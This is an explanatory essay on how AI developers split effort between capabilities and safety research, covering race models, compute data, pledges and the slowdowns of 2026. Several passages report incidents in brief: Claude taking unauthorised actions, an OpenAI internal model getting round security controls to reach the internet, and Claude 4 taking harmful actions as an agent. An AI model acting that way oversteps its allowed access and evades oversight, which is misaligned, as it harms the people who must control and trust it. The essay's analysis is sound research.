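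The order also depends on whether safety research gets easier as models improve. In Gan's main model, it doesn't. Safety's share would grow relative to customers' share only if safety research became more than three times as productive over the period. The AI Futures Project thinks time is much more valuable late in development because smarter AI can help with the research. If productivity tripled and half of what researchers learned at the start had become useless by the end, the best time for a year-long pause would move from the beginning to month nine. But a pause at the beginning would still cut the chance of catastrophe by 45 percentage points, compared with 48 for a pause at month nine.

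### How far to trust the numbers

All the probabilities in Gan's papers depend on the judgments of one group, the AI Futures Project. It gave the 75% risk and the 18 months "for the sake of example", described itself as highly uncertain, and had spent less than a week on its proposals. Gan acknowledges this and also reports results for lower risks, but figures such as 57.68% still look far more precise than the guesses behind them.

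The productivity of safety research is the weakest input, because nobody has measured how much a month of it reduces the chance of catastrophe. The models use an estimate that assumes it helps, so their results can't show that it does. Gan gets the 8.3% from another of the group's example figures, that a cap on risk might lower the chance of catastrophe from 75% to about 40%. To get a monthly rate, Gan assumes that the whole reduction comes from a 12-month pause at the start, with safety research continuing at its usual share, though the group's proposal included no such pause. If the pause left a 50% risk instead of 40%, the plan that lowers the risk to 51% would lower it only to 58%. If the pause left a 30% risk, the plan would lower it to 43%.

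The threshold for whether safety compute should come from customers or capabilities research stays between 62% and 65% when Gan changes the assumptions about danger, but it depends heavily on how customers value AI services. The main model assumes that this value rises with the square root of compute. If it rises with the fourth root, so that extra compute loses value to customers faster, the threshold is 240%. Customers can't use more than 100% of compute, so it is then always better to take safety compute from capabilities research. If value rises with compute to the power of three-quarters, the threshold is 43%, and it is better to take the compute from customers even if they can't use any of the freed compute. The best source also depends on the starting split. A laboratory that spends more than 64% of its compute on capabilities research at full speed should take safety compute from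 that research however much customers can use, and some company accounts suggest shares that high.

The main results of both papers also rely on the very convenient assumption that the danger ends when development does, perhaps because expert-level AI that is still under control can help make its successors safe. If operating the final model remained as dangerous as before, and safety research still reduced the hazard only gradually, a constant safety share of 14.5% would leave a 99% chance of catastrophe.

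The models represent rivals only by the 12-month limit on delay. The AI Futures Project estimates that American companies lead Chinese ones by four to eight months, but that China would need about a year to catch up if American development stopped, since much of its progress comes from copying American models. Learn-then-replay uses the whole year at the start. If China could catch up in eight months, Gan's formula implies that the policy would need safety research to be at least 82% as productive as assumed, instead of 69%. A real rival might also respond to a year-long stop by hurrying to overtake the leader or by stopping as well, and either response would change how long the leader could delay without losing its lead.

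## Whether competing developers would make the shift

Several companies are building frontier AI. Each keeps the sales it gains by moving fast, while a catastrophe would hurt them all. The split between capabilities and safety research that is best for society may therefore be one that no company would choose on its own.

### The value of coming first

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model in which n teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A disaster is worth 0 to everyone, a team's own success is worth 1, and a rival's success is worth 1 − e, so e is how much more a team values its own success than a rival's.

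Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, even its own. If a team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Taking the win from a rival is worth s × e, so the expected gain is εse/μ. But the team might have won anyway, with probability 1/n, and its AI is now more likely to fail. That costs ε/n. Teams stop cutting safety when the gain equals the cost, which happens at

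s = μ/(en),

or at full safety if this comes to more than 1.

In a model of a race between AI teams, e measures how much a team gains by coming first, s is the level of safety it chooses, from 0 to 1, and μ is the importance of capability relative to safety in deciding who wins. When μ is 1 and e is 0.5, two teams choose full safety. If e rises to 1, they choose s = 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50%. With five teams and e still at 1, the chance is 80%. The more a team gains by coming first, the less safety it chooses, even though it knows the risk exactly. The model assumes that safety work only slows a team down, so it doesn't apply to safety work that also makes a product sell better.

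### Whether more competitors make it worse

In the formula, each extra team reduces safety. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, reach a similar result for firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. If the industry's total resources are fixed, splitting them among more firms shifts resources from safety to speed. Above a critical number of firms, all of them race even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. Dziuda explains, in an account by UChicago Harris (2026), that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part in the race, so it may as well try to win.

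In an earlier model that Polborn developed alone (Polborn, 2025), the danger comes from adding a second competitor, and further competitors make everyone less reckless. In both this model and the later one, two rivals are more dangerous than one developer, but the models have conflicting implications for whether a regulator should allow a sixth company to join five.

### When slowing down together can last

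In those models, a company can't see a rival slow down and then slow down too. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change speed at any moment, from a complete pause to full speed. A safety threshold, which represents the state of safety research and institutions, rises at a fixed fraction g of full speed. If the more advanced firm goes above the threshold, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits.

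At full speed, a firm's own progress raises its profits at a rate α, and its rival's progress lowers them at a rate β. In the simplest case, the hazard is a constant λ whenever the leading firm is above the threshold. Two firms that start level at the threshold can either race or slow down to keep pace with safety. If both race, each firm's profits grow faster by (1 − g)(α − β), so no agreement to slow down can last if λ is below this value. A firm that slows down alone gives up more, (1 − g)α, because its rival keeps advancing. If λ is above (1 − g)α, a firm in the lead would rather slow down for a while even if its rival never does, and permanent racing is no longer an equilibrium. Between the two values, either outcome can persist, because both firms would prefer to slow down together but each will race if it expects the other to.

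For example, suppose α is 30% a year, β is 20% a year and g is 0.5. The two cutoffs are then 5% and 15% a year. If g rises to 0.8, so that safety advances at 80% of full speed, they fall to 2% and 6%. At a hazard of 8% a year, permanent racing is therefore possible at the lower value of g but not at the higher one. Faster safety research makes restraint easier to sustain because firms give up less growth by waiting for it. But the speed of safety research is an input to the model, so the result doesn't show that either firm would pay to increase it.

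Slowing down also has to start early enough. If safety is already far behind, the leading firm keeps racing because waiting for safety to catch up would mean giving up too much growth and remaining exposed to disaster in the meantime.

Restraint is harder to sustain when each firm's progress stays hidden until it releases a system, because a firm can race unnoticed and build a lead before its rival reacts. In the example with g at one half, and with firms discounting future profits at 25% a year, restraint at a hazard of 6% can last only if the delay before release is at most about six months. At a hazard of 10%, the delay can be as long as about three years. Fudenberg and Koh suggest letting an outside evaluator follow internal research, so that rivals could learn that a firm is racing before it releases a system.

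This seems to contradict Armstrong and colleagues, who find that information increases the danger. With two teams and both μ and e at 1, the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 67% when the teams know their own capabilities, and is also 67% when they know each other's. But those teams choose their safety level only once, so they can't use what they learn to enforce a bargain. In *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, Emery-Xu finds that public information is safer than private information unless small advantages largely decide the race. The case for openness looks stronger for companies that can watch each other for years.

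Tan (2026) reaches a more pessimistic result in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*. If a catastrophe would hurt both players equally whoever caused it, its size cancels out when each decides whether to wait, so a greater danger doesn't discourage racing. Tan assumes that the rival is already accelerating and that second place is worth almost nothing, so a player who waits neither prevents the catastrophe nor protects anything of value. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, by contrast, a leader that pauses lowers the hazard, and the firm in second place still makes money. Their assumption about second place fits today's AI companies better, since OpenAI and Anthropic both earn tens of billions of dollars a year. Tan's assumption may fit a contest between governments that expect the winner to dominate the loser.

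### How large the gap might be

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) adds competitors to the model of a laboratory dividing its compute. Three laboratories each choose a fixed share of compute for capabilities research. Finishing earlier improves a laboratory's chance of winning a commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any laboratory wipes out the value of all three. A common rule sets the same share for every laboratory, at the level that is best for them jointly.

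| Who chooses | Compute for capabilities research | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two competing laboratories | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Three competing laboratories | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four or five competing laboratories | 95% | 15 months | 81% |
| Common rule, at most a year's delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Common rule, no limit on delay | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

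The gap is this large because a competing laboratory demands much more in return for waiting. It accepts another month of delay only if this lowers the total hazard by at least

Nr + κ(N − 1)π,

where N is the number of laboratories, r the monthly discount rate, κ how much a month's head start improves the odds of winning, and π the prize's share of everything the industry stands to gain. With three laboratories, r at 0.25%, κ at 0.075 and π at one half, this comes to 8.3 percentage points of hazard. Fear of losing the prize accounts for 7.5 of them. Under a common rule nobody gains a head start, so a reduction of 0.25 points is enough.

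One laboratory that adopts the 0.06% share alone achieves about a quarter of what the common rule would. Its rivals cut their own shares from 50% to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that rivals slow down when one firm credibly commits to caution. At least in these models, restraint by one company is therefore not pointless, because rivals respond to it, but it is a poor substitute for a rule.

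Requiring more safety research without limiting speed also reduces risk less than one might hope. If every laboratory has to spend 25% of its compute on safety instead of 5%, competing laboratories raise their capabilities share to 75%, and the risk falls only to 54%. Gan applies this result to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026 and which commits them to safety controls and audits but does not limit their speed.

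In that scenario, customers receive no compute, which is possible only because the model's laboratories earn nothing from customers before the end of the period. Real companies need the revenue, which limits how far they can race. Gan also chose κ to make three competing laboratories spend 50% on capabilities, so the strength of the contest is an assumption rather than a measurement. Even if racing carries a 25% risk instead of 75%, the common rule still lowers the risk, to 4%.

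### What people do in a simulated race

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) tests how people behave in an AI race, whereas models describe how rational players would behave. The study recruited 471 people online to play competing companies. After dropouts and other exclusions, its main analysis covers 2,888 choices by 338 participants.

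In each round, two players simultaneously chose Safe or Unsafe development. Safe moved a player forward one step and Unsafe one and a half. Players also earned more points each round by choosing Unsafe, which gave them 2.4 against a Safe opponent and 2 against an Unsafe one, compared with 1 and 0.6 for Safe. The race lasted at least five rounds, with a 20% chance of ending after the fifth and each later round. When it ended, the player further ahead won 100 points, or the two split the prize if they were level. But a player who won or tied could suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the treatment.

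Over an average race of nine rounds, two players who always choose Safe expect 59 points each, compared with 27 each if both always choose Unsafe and the maximum risk is 60%. But a single Unsafe round is enough to beat an opponent who always plays Safe. Even when the maximum risk is 90%, one Unsafe round in nine carries only a 10% risk of a setback and raises the expected payoff from 59 to about 99. People often chose Unsafe in every treatment, which is unsurprising given these payoffs.

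The experiment did not support the researchers' preregistered predictions. People were no more cautious at a maximum risk of 90% than at 60%, and their general attitude to risk, measured in a separate task, did not predict their choices. Participants in the 10% treatment, which the researchers added later, apparently chose Unsafe more often, although one figure caption states the opposite.

The researchers then looked for other patterns, and the clearest was imitation. After an opponent chose Unsafe, the odds that a participant would do so in the next round were roughly twice as high. The evidence that falling behind makes people reckless, the effect in the paper's title, is weaker. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step a participant was behind raised the odds of choosing Unsafe by about a third. That result is barely statistically significant, and it isn't significant without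 a control for the participant's first choice. Among participants who had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe opponent, the estimate goes the other way, with those ahead more likely to choose Unsafe again. The effect may well be real, but this experiment is only suggestive evidence for it.

The experiment is even weaker evidence about companies. Every participant had a rival, so it can't show how much less risk people would have taken without one. It never varied the prize, so it can't test the main claim of the race models. Only the winner risked a setback, whereas the AI catastrophes in those models hurt everyone. Companies also have months to decide, and their boards, lawyers and customers can influence the decision. The experiment can still show that people tend to take more risks when a rival does, even when their own money is at stake. A company's managers might do the same, which would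 make early signals of restraint valuable.

AI models can't easily replace human players. In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had seven models play the game in races of up to five players. Adding competitors had no consistent effect, and models that could reproduce the rules sometimes failed to track the state of the race.

### How news of fast adoption changes the race

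Suppose all the companies learn that people will adopt the next generation of AI twice as fast as expected. Society then has more reason to want safeguards early, since more people will be exposed to a fault before anyone can correct it, but the companies can also expect to make more money soon. Google and Microsoft hurried out products after ChatGPT's launch, as the race models would predict.

A bigger market doesn't necessarily make a race worse. In Gan's model, laboratories' choices depend on the share of the value that goes to the winner, so they don't change if fast adoption doubles the value of every surviving laboratory, whether it leads or follows.

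| Prize as a share of what the industry stands to gain | Compute for capabilities research | Chance of catastrophe if laboratories compete | Under a common rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 8% | 49% | 6% |
| 50% | 50% | 75% | 6% |
| 75% | 95% | 81% | 6% |

Halving or doubling κ, the importance of a head start, has almost the same effect as moving to the first or last row. A company's reaction should therefore depend less on how many people will adopt AI than on whether they will stay with the first good system they try. Fast adoption gives a company a strong reason to rush if customers build their business around the first model they use, but little extra reason if they can easily move to a better one six months later.

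The two-firm model can account for a rise in danger as well as in profit. In the earlier example, with cutoffs of 5% and 15%, restraint can last at a hazard of 8%. If fast adoption raises α from 30% to 40% and leaves β at 20%, the lower cutoff rises to 10%. Restraint then collapses unless fast adoption also raises the hazard to at least 10%. If β also rises by ten points, because customers switch suppliers more readily, the lower cutoff stays at 5% and restraint remains possible. But the upper cutoff rises from 15% to 20%, so racing can persist at higher hazards.

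Companies in these models also count only their own losses. If fast adoption means that a disaster would harm a billion people instead of 100 million, a government should care much more about preventing it, but a company that would be ruined either way faces the same payoffs. News of fast adoption can therefore give a government good reason to impose a common limit while giving each company a reason to put more into capabilities. Tan proposes liability for unsafe deployment and a requirement to share the winner's prize, which would bring companies' incentives closer to the government's.

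### Whether one researcher's move matters

A researcher who moves from capabilities to safety changes both the amount of capabilities work and the amount of safety work. Hinton's consolation that somebody else would have done what he did applies only to the capabilities work.

Replacement is rarely complete. If a job stays empty for four months and the new person is 90% as productive, the company loses about 40% of a year's work in the first year and 10% a year after that. Hiring a replacement can also push up pay, which attracts people to capabilities research but makes companies cut jobs. If a 1% rise in pay attracts S% more people and makes companies cut D% of their jobs, each departure shrinks the capabilities workforce by D/(S + D) of a person, which is one-third if S is 2 and D is 1. If companies will pay whatever it takes to fill every job, D is close to zero and replacement is almost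 complete. It is also more complete if a company can make up for missing staff with more compute. Gan's model does not include staff, so it does not account for replacement.

Likewise, a researcher who takes a safety job that an equally good candidate wanted adds little to safety research, unless that candidate goes on to do other safety work. If the rejected candidate takes the vacated capabilities job, the two have just swapped jobs. Moving to safety research does the most good when a safety team has money but can't find qualified people, or when the researcher starts work that nobody else would have done.

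Comparative advantage also affects which researchers should move. Suppose Ana can do ten units of capabilities work a year or six of safety work, and Ben can do five of either. A company that wants both kinds of work should move Ben first, because it loses one unit of capabilities work for each unit of safety work it gains, compared with about 1.7 if it moves Ana. Someone who thinks capabilities are advancing dangerously fast would prefer that Ana moved, because losing her slows capabilities work more. If the company can easily replace either of them, the lost capabilities work hardly matters, and Ana is the better choice because she does more safety work.

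A forecast of fast adoption makes companies keener to fill capabilities jobs and raises the pay they offer, so a researcher who leaves for safety work slows capabilities research less. The higher pay also draws other candidates away from safety, so a safety job is more likely to stay empty if that researcher doesn't take it. For an individual, the forecast is therefore a better reason to take up neglected safety work than to expect that leaving will slow capabilities research.

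## How research effort has been divided, and how far it can be moved

Data on papers, staff and computing power give mixed evidence on whether many researchers have moved to safety since ChatGPT's launch. Safety's share of papers has clearly risen. The number of safety researchers has grown too, but probably no faster than the companies that build AI. The few figures on computing power don't go back far enough to show a trend.

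### Papers

Before ChatGPT, safety made up 2% of AI research, according to figures from Georgetown University's Emerging Technology Observatory reported in Semafor's *Despite the AI safety hype, a new study finds little research*. The share was 5% among the 172,621 papers that American authors published between 2017 and 2021, and 1% in China.

Safety's share of papers at the main machine-learning conferences has since risen steeply, from 0.3% in 2019 to 8.3% in 2026. *How much of ML research is about AI safety* covers all 55,794 papers accepted by ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS in those years, except those from NeurIPS 2026. A language model used each paper's title and abstract to sort it into safety, general capabilities or neighbouring fields such as fairness. Safety's share rose especially fast between 2023 and 2024, about when papers begun after ChatGPT's launch would have appeared. ChatGPT probably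 contributed, but researchers also had much better models to study by then.

The number of safety papers grew as well as their share. The three conferences accepted nine in 2019, and two of them accepted 999 in 2026. Meanwhile, the number of accepted papers on all subjects roughly quadrupled, with about eight extra papers on other subjects for every extra safety paper. Safety research grew without any visible contraction in the rest of the field, which is quite different from the change of priorities Bengio had in mind.

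Most of the new safety papers came from researchers with no known link to a specialist safety organisation or funder. Five of the nine papers in 2019 had such a link, compared with 150 of the 954 papers from 2026 that could be checked. This suggests that ordinary machine-learning researchers can take up safety topics without joining a dedicated institute, though it doesn't show what they would otherwise have worked on.

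The growth also wasn't aimed specifically at fast deployment. The largest topic was interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, with 657 papers over the whole period. Only nine papers were about control, which means getting useful work out of a model safely even if it is trying to misbehave. The true number is higher, because conference counts miss the many safety results that appear only as preprints or blog posts. Still, *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) found that just 4% of the corporate AI papers in its sample addressed high-stakes risks from systems in use. A forecast of fast adoption should make those risks more urgent.

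### Staff and computing power

By rough counts, about 300 people worked full time on technical AI safety in 2022 and about 600 in 2025. Non-technical work, such as policy, grew from about 100 people to 500. Over the same period, OpenAI alone grew from a few hundred employees to a few thousand. Most of them don't do capabilities research, but safety's share of researchers at the leading companies probably did not rise. In March 2026 the columnist Parmy Olson roughly estimated staffing at companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic and concluded that everyone working on safety might fit on one transatlantic flight (*Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*).

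In a rare disclosure, Anthropic estimated that safety work used about 6% of its AI research and development compute between 13 and 20 July 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). Research driven by AI systems used about 12%. Anthropic released these figures in September in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which proposes that companies regularly report how they allocate compute. One week is a small sample, and there is no 2023 figure to compare it with, so outsiders cannot tell whether the share has changed.

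The 6% is a share of research compute only. Gan provides a bound for estimating the share of all compute, drawn from Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which the company filed before selling shares to the public. Paying customers accounted for at most 38% of Anthropic's compute spending in 2025 and at most 27% in the first half of 2026. The remaining spending, at least 62% and then at least 73%, went to research, model development, internal use and free users. If all of that 73% had been research and development, safety would have received a little over 4% of Anthropic's compute, which is close to the 5% Gan's model assumes for a laboratory at full speed.

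The share of compute not used to serve paying customers rose from at least 62% to at least 73% in about a year. Safety would therefore have gained chips even if its share of research had stayed at 6%, though capabilities would have gained far more. Other companies' splits vary. Gan cites estimates that about three-quarters of OpenAI's compute spending went to research and development in 2024 and about half in 2025. None of these estimates separates safety from other research.

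A low compute share doesn't necessarily mean that safety is short of people. Training a large model takes enormous numbers of chips, while a researcher studying the inside of an existing model may need very few. So 6% of compute could support much more than 6% of the research staff.

### Promises and outcomes

Two well-known targets were much higher than 6%. In July 2023 OpenAI pledged to devote, over four years, 20% of the compute it had secured by then to making superintelligence safe. In 2024 Bengio and more than 20 co-authors recommended spending at least a third of AI research and development budgets on safety and ethical use.

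OpenAI based its pledge on a forecast that superintelligence could arrive within the decade, and said it wanted to solve the main technical problems of controlling superintelligence in four years. But the pledge covered 20% of the compute OpenAI already had, not 20% of what it would have later. If its compute doubled every year, the pledged amount would be 1.25% of the total after four years.

OpenAI apparently failed to keep even this promise. In May 2024 *Fortune* reported, citing people familiar with the safety team, that the team's compute never came close to 20% and that OpenAI's leadership repeatedly refused its requests for more. OpenAI dissolved the team that month, after its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned. Leike's complaint that safety had taken a back seat to products suggests that ChatGPT's success was part of the reason. OpenAI made the pledge because it forecast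 superintelligence, but that forecast wasn't enough to secure the team's compute once hundreds of engineers wanted the same chips for products people were already using.

The recommendation of a third was never a pledge. To meet it, Anthropic would have to increase safety's share of its research compute more than fivefold. The comparison is loose, because the recommendation covers money as well as compute and includes work on ethical use that Anthropic may not count as safety. But differences in definition can't explain most of a gap this large.

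A promise about compute is at least physically easy to keep. According to Gan, Anthropic's filing describes its compute as "a single, fungible pool" that the company directs among research, model development, customers and internal use. If so, a company can move chips to safety research almost at once, and the obstacle is the money they could earn in other uses. The filing also warns that some infrastructure might suit Anthropic poorly if its needs changed, but safety researchers mostly need the same hardware as everyone else.

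### What companies changed in 2026

In August 2026 OpenAI paused its largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model improves by practising tasks. Heath (2026), in *Will Anthropic slow down?*, reports that the company wanted to study what Sam Altman called "various degrees of misalignment". OpenAI also expanded its monitoring of models, which added roughly 20% to the compute needed for the monitored work. Anthropic initially responded that its own safeguards prevented the kind of behaviour that might require such a pause, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

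Less than two weeks later, Anthropic disclosed that it had slowed parts of its model development after Claude took unauthorised actions. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that the company moved around 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. It also gave safeguard and security work to researchers who normally do pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model. Product teams stopped developing new features in the meantime. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* attributes the incidents to poor operational security and to the model's motivated reasoning and willingness to take harmful actions.

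This is the best evidence that a company can move skilled people quickly, but weaker evidence that it can move them into safety *research*. A good engineer can help secure a computer system within days, but finding out why a model reasons dishonestly takes different skills. Anthropic set security criteria that each reassigned team had to meet, which suggests that at least some of the moves were temporary.

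OpenAI delayed training its most powerful models in September after an internal model got round security controls and gained unauthorised access to the internet, according to *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026). On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced further steps, which he did not attribute to an incident. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) argues that stopping AI development is neither feasible nor desirable, but that developers need to slow down enough to get through the most dangerous stretch safely.

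Anthropic has taken steps to delay different stages of AI development and release. It delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, which postpones the arrival of new capabilities. It will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for capabilities research, which postpones internal use. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reports that it also paused the general release of new frontier models. The company also plans to reassign more than 100 additional engineers to its safety team, according to Deutscher (2026), in *Dario Amodei outlines AI policy suggestions, Anthropic’s internal safety efforts*. That is a large transfer for one company if the worldwide count of about 600 technical safety researchers in 2025 was roughly right.

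The AI Futures Project estimated that the six-week training delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, although the group thinks this is slightly too low (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). The effect is small probably mainly because capabilities research continues during the delay, and researchers can put the resulting improvements into the model when training starts.

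A waiting period has a larger effect because it applies to every new model and slows the research that produces the next one. Lifland gives estimates for two milestones. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the same group's model to estimate the delay to superintelligence.

| Waiting period | Delay to full automation of AI research (Lifland) | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work (Lifland) | Delay to superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) |
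|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 days | about 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days |

Lifland's estimates in the second row are for the 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants the law to require. He assumes, generously, that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model. Gould and Bostock explain that the effect is modest because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Amodei had hoped that slower development would provide an extra year or two. Lifland thinks that making the risk very low would take many years and probably require an agreement with China.

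But two or three days understates the value of the training delay. Anthropic said it wanted the six weeks mainly to improve its security and alignment before training began. If it succeeds, the new model will be harder to steal from the day it exists, even if that day comes hardly any later. Outsiders can't yet tell how much Anthropic is giving up. A commenter on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) wondered whether the company had simply reached a point in its normal cycle when it would have used the chips for later stages of training anyway.

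The companies attributed these decisions to misbehaving models, weak security and rapidly improving capabilities. They did not cite forecasts of how fast people would adopt the next model. Anthropic's pause on general release, the only step aimed at the public, slows adoption rather than responding to a forecast of it.

Slowing capabilities research could also make adoption faster. IFP, an American think tank, defines pacing as moving resources out of dangerous kinds of automated AI research once they pass a threshold. Those resources could go to safety, but a company could equally use them to serve customers and build new applications, which would spread existing AI more quickly. A reduction in capabilities research therefore doesn't show that safety research has gained.

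### Pressure from inside the companies

In July 2026, 1,386 employees of these companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), the open letter that prompted the AI Futures Project's proposals. They asked for the option to slow down later, and described the competitive pressure on each company not to slow down alone. They did not ask their employers to move a particular share of staff or compute to safety.

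Top researchers have unusual bargaining power because there are so few of them. *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) reports that competition for staff has pushed the largest pay packages into the hundreds of millions of dollars. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, dropped plans to give another $25 million to a pro-AI political group that some researchers had criticised. Employees also say they helped persuade OpenAI to work with state lawmakers instead of resisting regulation. The company backed a transparency bill in Illinois and an auditing bill in California, though a spokesperson said its policy positions ultimately follow from what it sees in its own technology.

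These are changes in politics and policy, and Curi describes no case in which employee pressure moved a fixed share of research to safety. Employees' influence also has limits. OpenAI fired three people in October for allegedly mishandling sensitive information, which Curi reads as a sign of how much dissent it will tolerate. When the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and publicly attacked its safety practices, several colleagues endorsed his concerns but stayed. Financial pressure is also hard for employees to outweigh. Mills (2026), in *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox*, cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that companies will spend more than $7 trillion on scaling AI over five years, and they will need to earn a return on it.

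Anthropic's behaviour in the autumn shows how hard it is to tell a company's intentions from its statements. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, read the October filing to mean that Anthropic would invite in outside evaluators unilaterally but would slow down only if the whole industry did. Five weeks later, Anthropic announced its own delay. Either it changed its mind, or the filing, which was written for investors, understated what it was willing to do. The delay was short enough that both explanations are plausible.

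### Why nobody can measure the split precisely

The measured share of safety research depends heavily on what people count. Emerging Technology Observatory's *How we define AI safety tools* explains that the Observatory had to write its own definition because no widely accepted one exists. Its 2% for the years before ChatGPT is several times the conference analysis's 0.3% for 2019. The Observatory's more recent counts, in *AI safety*, include 646 safety articles from Carnegie Mellon University alone between 2019 and 2024, and 588 from Tsinghua University in Beijing. The conference analysis found only 2,328 safety papers worldwide over a longer period, but it covers just three conferences and excludes work on subjects such as fairness and ordinary reliability. A trend within one dataset can be informative, but comparing the Observatory's 2% with the conference analysis's 8.3% would give very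 weak evidence that the share had grown.

Some work makes models both safer and more useful, and training on human feedback is the most important example. People compare pairs of answers from a model, a second model learns to predict which answers they prefer, and the first model is trained to produce answers that the second scores highly. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, several of whom worked on safety, published an influential version in 2017 as a way to teach AI goals that are hard to write down. In early 2022 OpenAI reported that people preferred the answers of a small model trained this way to those of GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger. OpenAI then used the same method to help turn an existing model into ChatGPT.

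Training on human feedback led models to refuse some dangerous requests, so it was safety research. It also helped start the race that many safety researchers now want to slow, so one could reasonably count it among the most consequential capabilities research of the decade. The conference analysis puts 457 papers under alignment training, the category that includes this kind of work. Excluding them would lower safety's share over the whole period from 4.2% to 3.4%.

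*Safetywashing*, a 2024 study led by Richard Ren at the Center for AI Safety, looked for the same overlap in test results. It combined many models' scores on ordinary benchmarks into one measure of general capability, then compared that measure with the models' scores on safety benchmarks. Many of the safety scores, including some for truthfulness and moral knowledge, rose closely with general capability. A company could therefore present an ordinary improvement in capability as progress on safety. Other measures didn't follow this pattern. More capable models, for example, had more knowledge that might help someone build a weapon. The study recommended concentrating on safety problems that greater capability alone doesn't solve.

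This was a useful warning, but a correlation doesn't show that safety work is worthless. Human feedback could produce a correlation by improving both scores at once. The study is also old for this field, and its models were mostly chatbots. Experience with agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision, has since shown that a good score in conversation may not reflect behaviour elsewhere.

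Company publications are an even worse guide to effort. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* used a language model to classify published research by title alone. According to *Safety blogs*, the sample had 59 posts from OpenAI, 86 from Anthropic and 233 papers from Google DeepMind. The analyst questions how closely this measure reflects what companies do. Companies have reasons to publish safety results and keep capability results secret, so safety's share of publications is probably higher than its share of effort. On the other hand, OpenAI's monitoring and the engineers Anthropic moved to security cost a lot of money and produce few papers.

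For these reasons, a target such as "one-third for safety" would be easy to meet by reclassifying existing work. Compute figures from independent auditors would be harder to manipulate, especially if the auditors listed training on human feedback separately.

### How long safety work takes, and how much it achieves

Some safety work produces benefits within weeks. Anthropic told Axios that it paused certain training environments while it installed real-time monitoring and strengthened the sealed-off systems in which it tests models. It thought six weeks was long enough to make a worthwhile improvement in security before its next training run. By contrast, more than five years passed between the 2017 paper on human feedback and ChatGPT, although for most of that time researchers had no comparable chatbot to apply the method to.

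A more recent case shows how safety work can lose its value when people start using AI differently. Claude 4, which Anthropic released in May 2025, sometimes took harmful actions when tested as an agent. In *Teaching Claude Why*, which Anthropic published in May 2026, Kutasov and colleagues explain that nearly all the relevant safety training had consisted of ordinary conversations, with no examples of tool use. That had been enough while people mostly used Claude to chat. The fix may well have reached users before the paper was published, but the problem arose because agents became important sooner than the training allowed for.

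Here, a forecast that many users would soon hand over whole tasks to Claude could have led the company to add examples of tool use earlier. A forecast of the number of users would have been little use. The researchers could have added the examples to training they were already doing, without leaving other work.

Kutasov and colleagues also found that some kinds of training protected much better than others. Training a model directly on situations like those in a test improved its score on that test, but not its behaviour in separate audits. Training it to advise people on ethical dilemmas, which looked much less like the test, cut its misbehaviour on the test to almost nothing. Documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow, and stories about AI systems behaving well, helped too. These experiments used older models and fictional test situations, so they can't show how much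 the training reduces the chance of a real disaster.

These results show that a single number can't describe safety productivity. Two teams of the same size could spend a year on the same fault, and one might improve the test score while the other improved the model. Gan's assumption that a month of safety research removes 8.3% of the remaining hazard averages over differences this large. The results also give reason to doubt that doubling safety staff would double protection, at least if the new staff were judged on test scores.

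Jack Lindsey, a researcher on Anthropic's interpretability team, wrote in December 2026 that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. If that is right, each new way of using AI may need its own safety work, and some of that work can start only when people know what the use will be. Faster deployment would then raise the demand for safety research that can respond quickly, however much research people had done beforehand.

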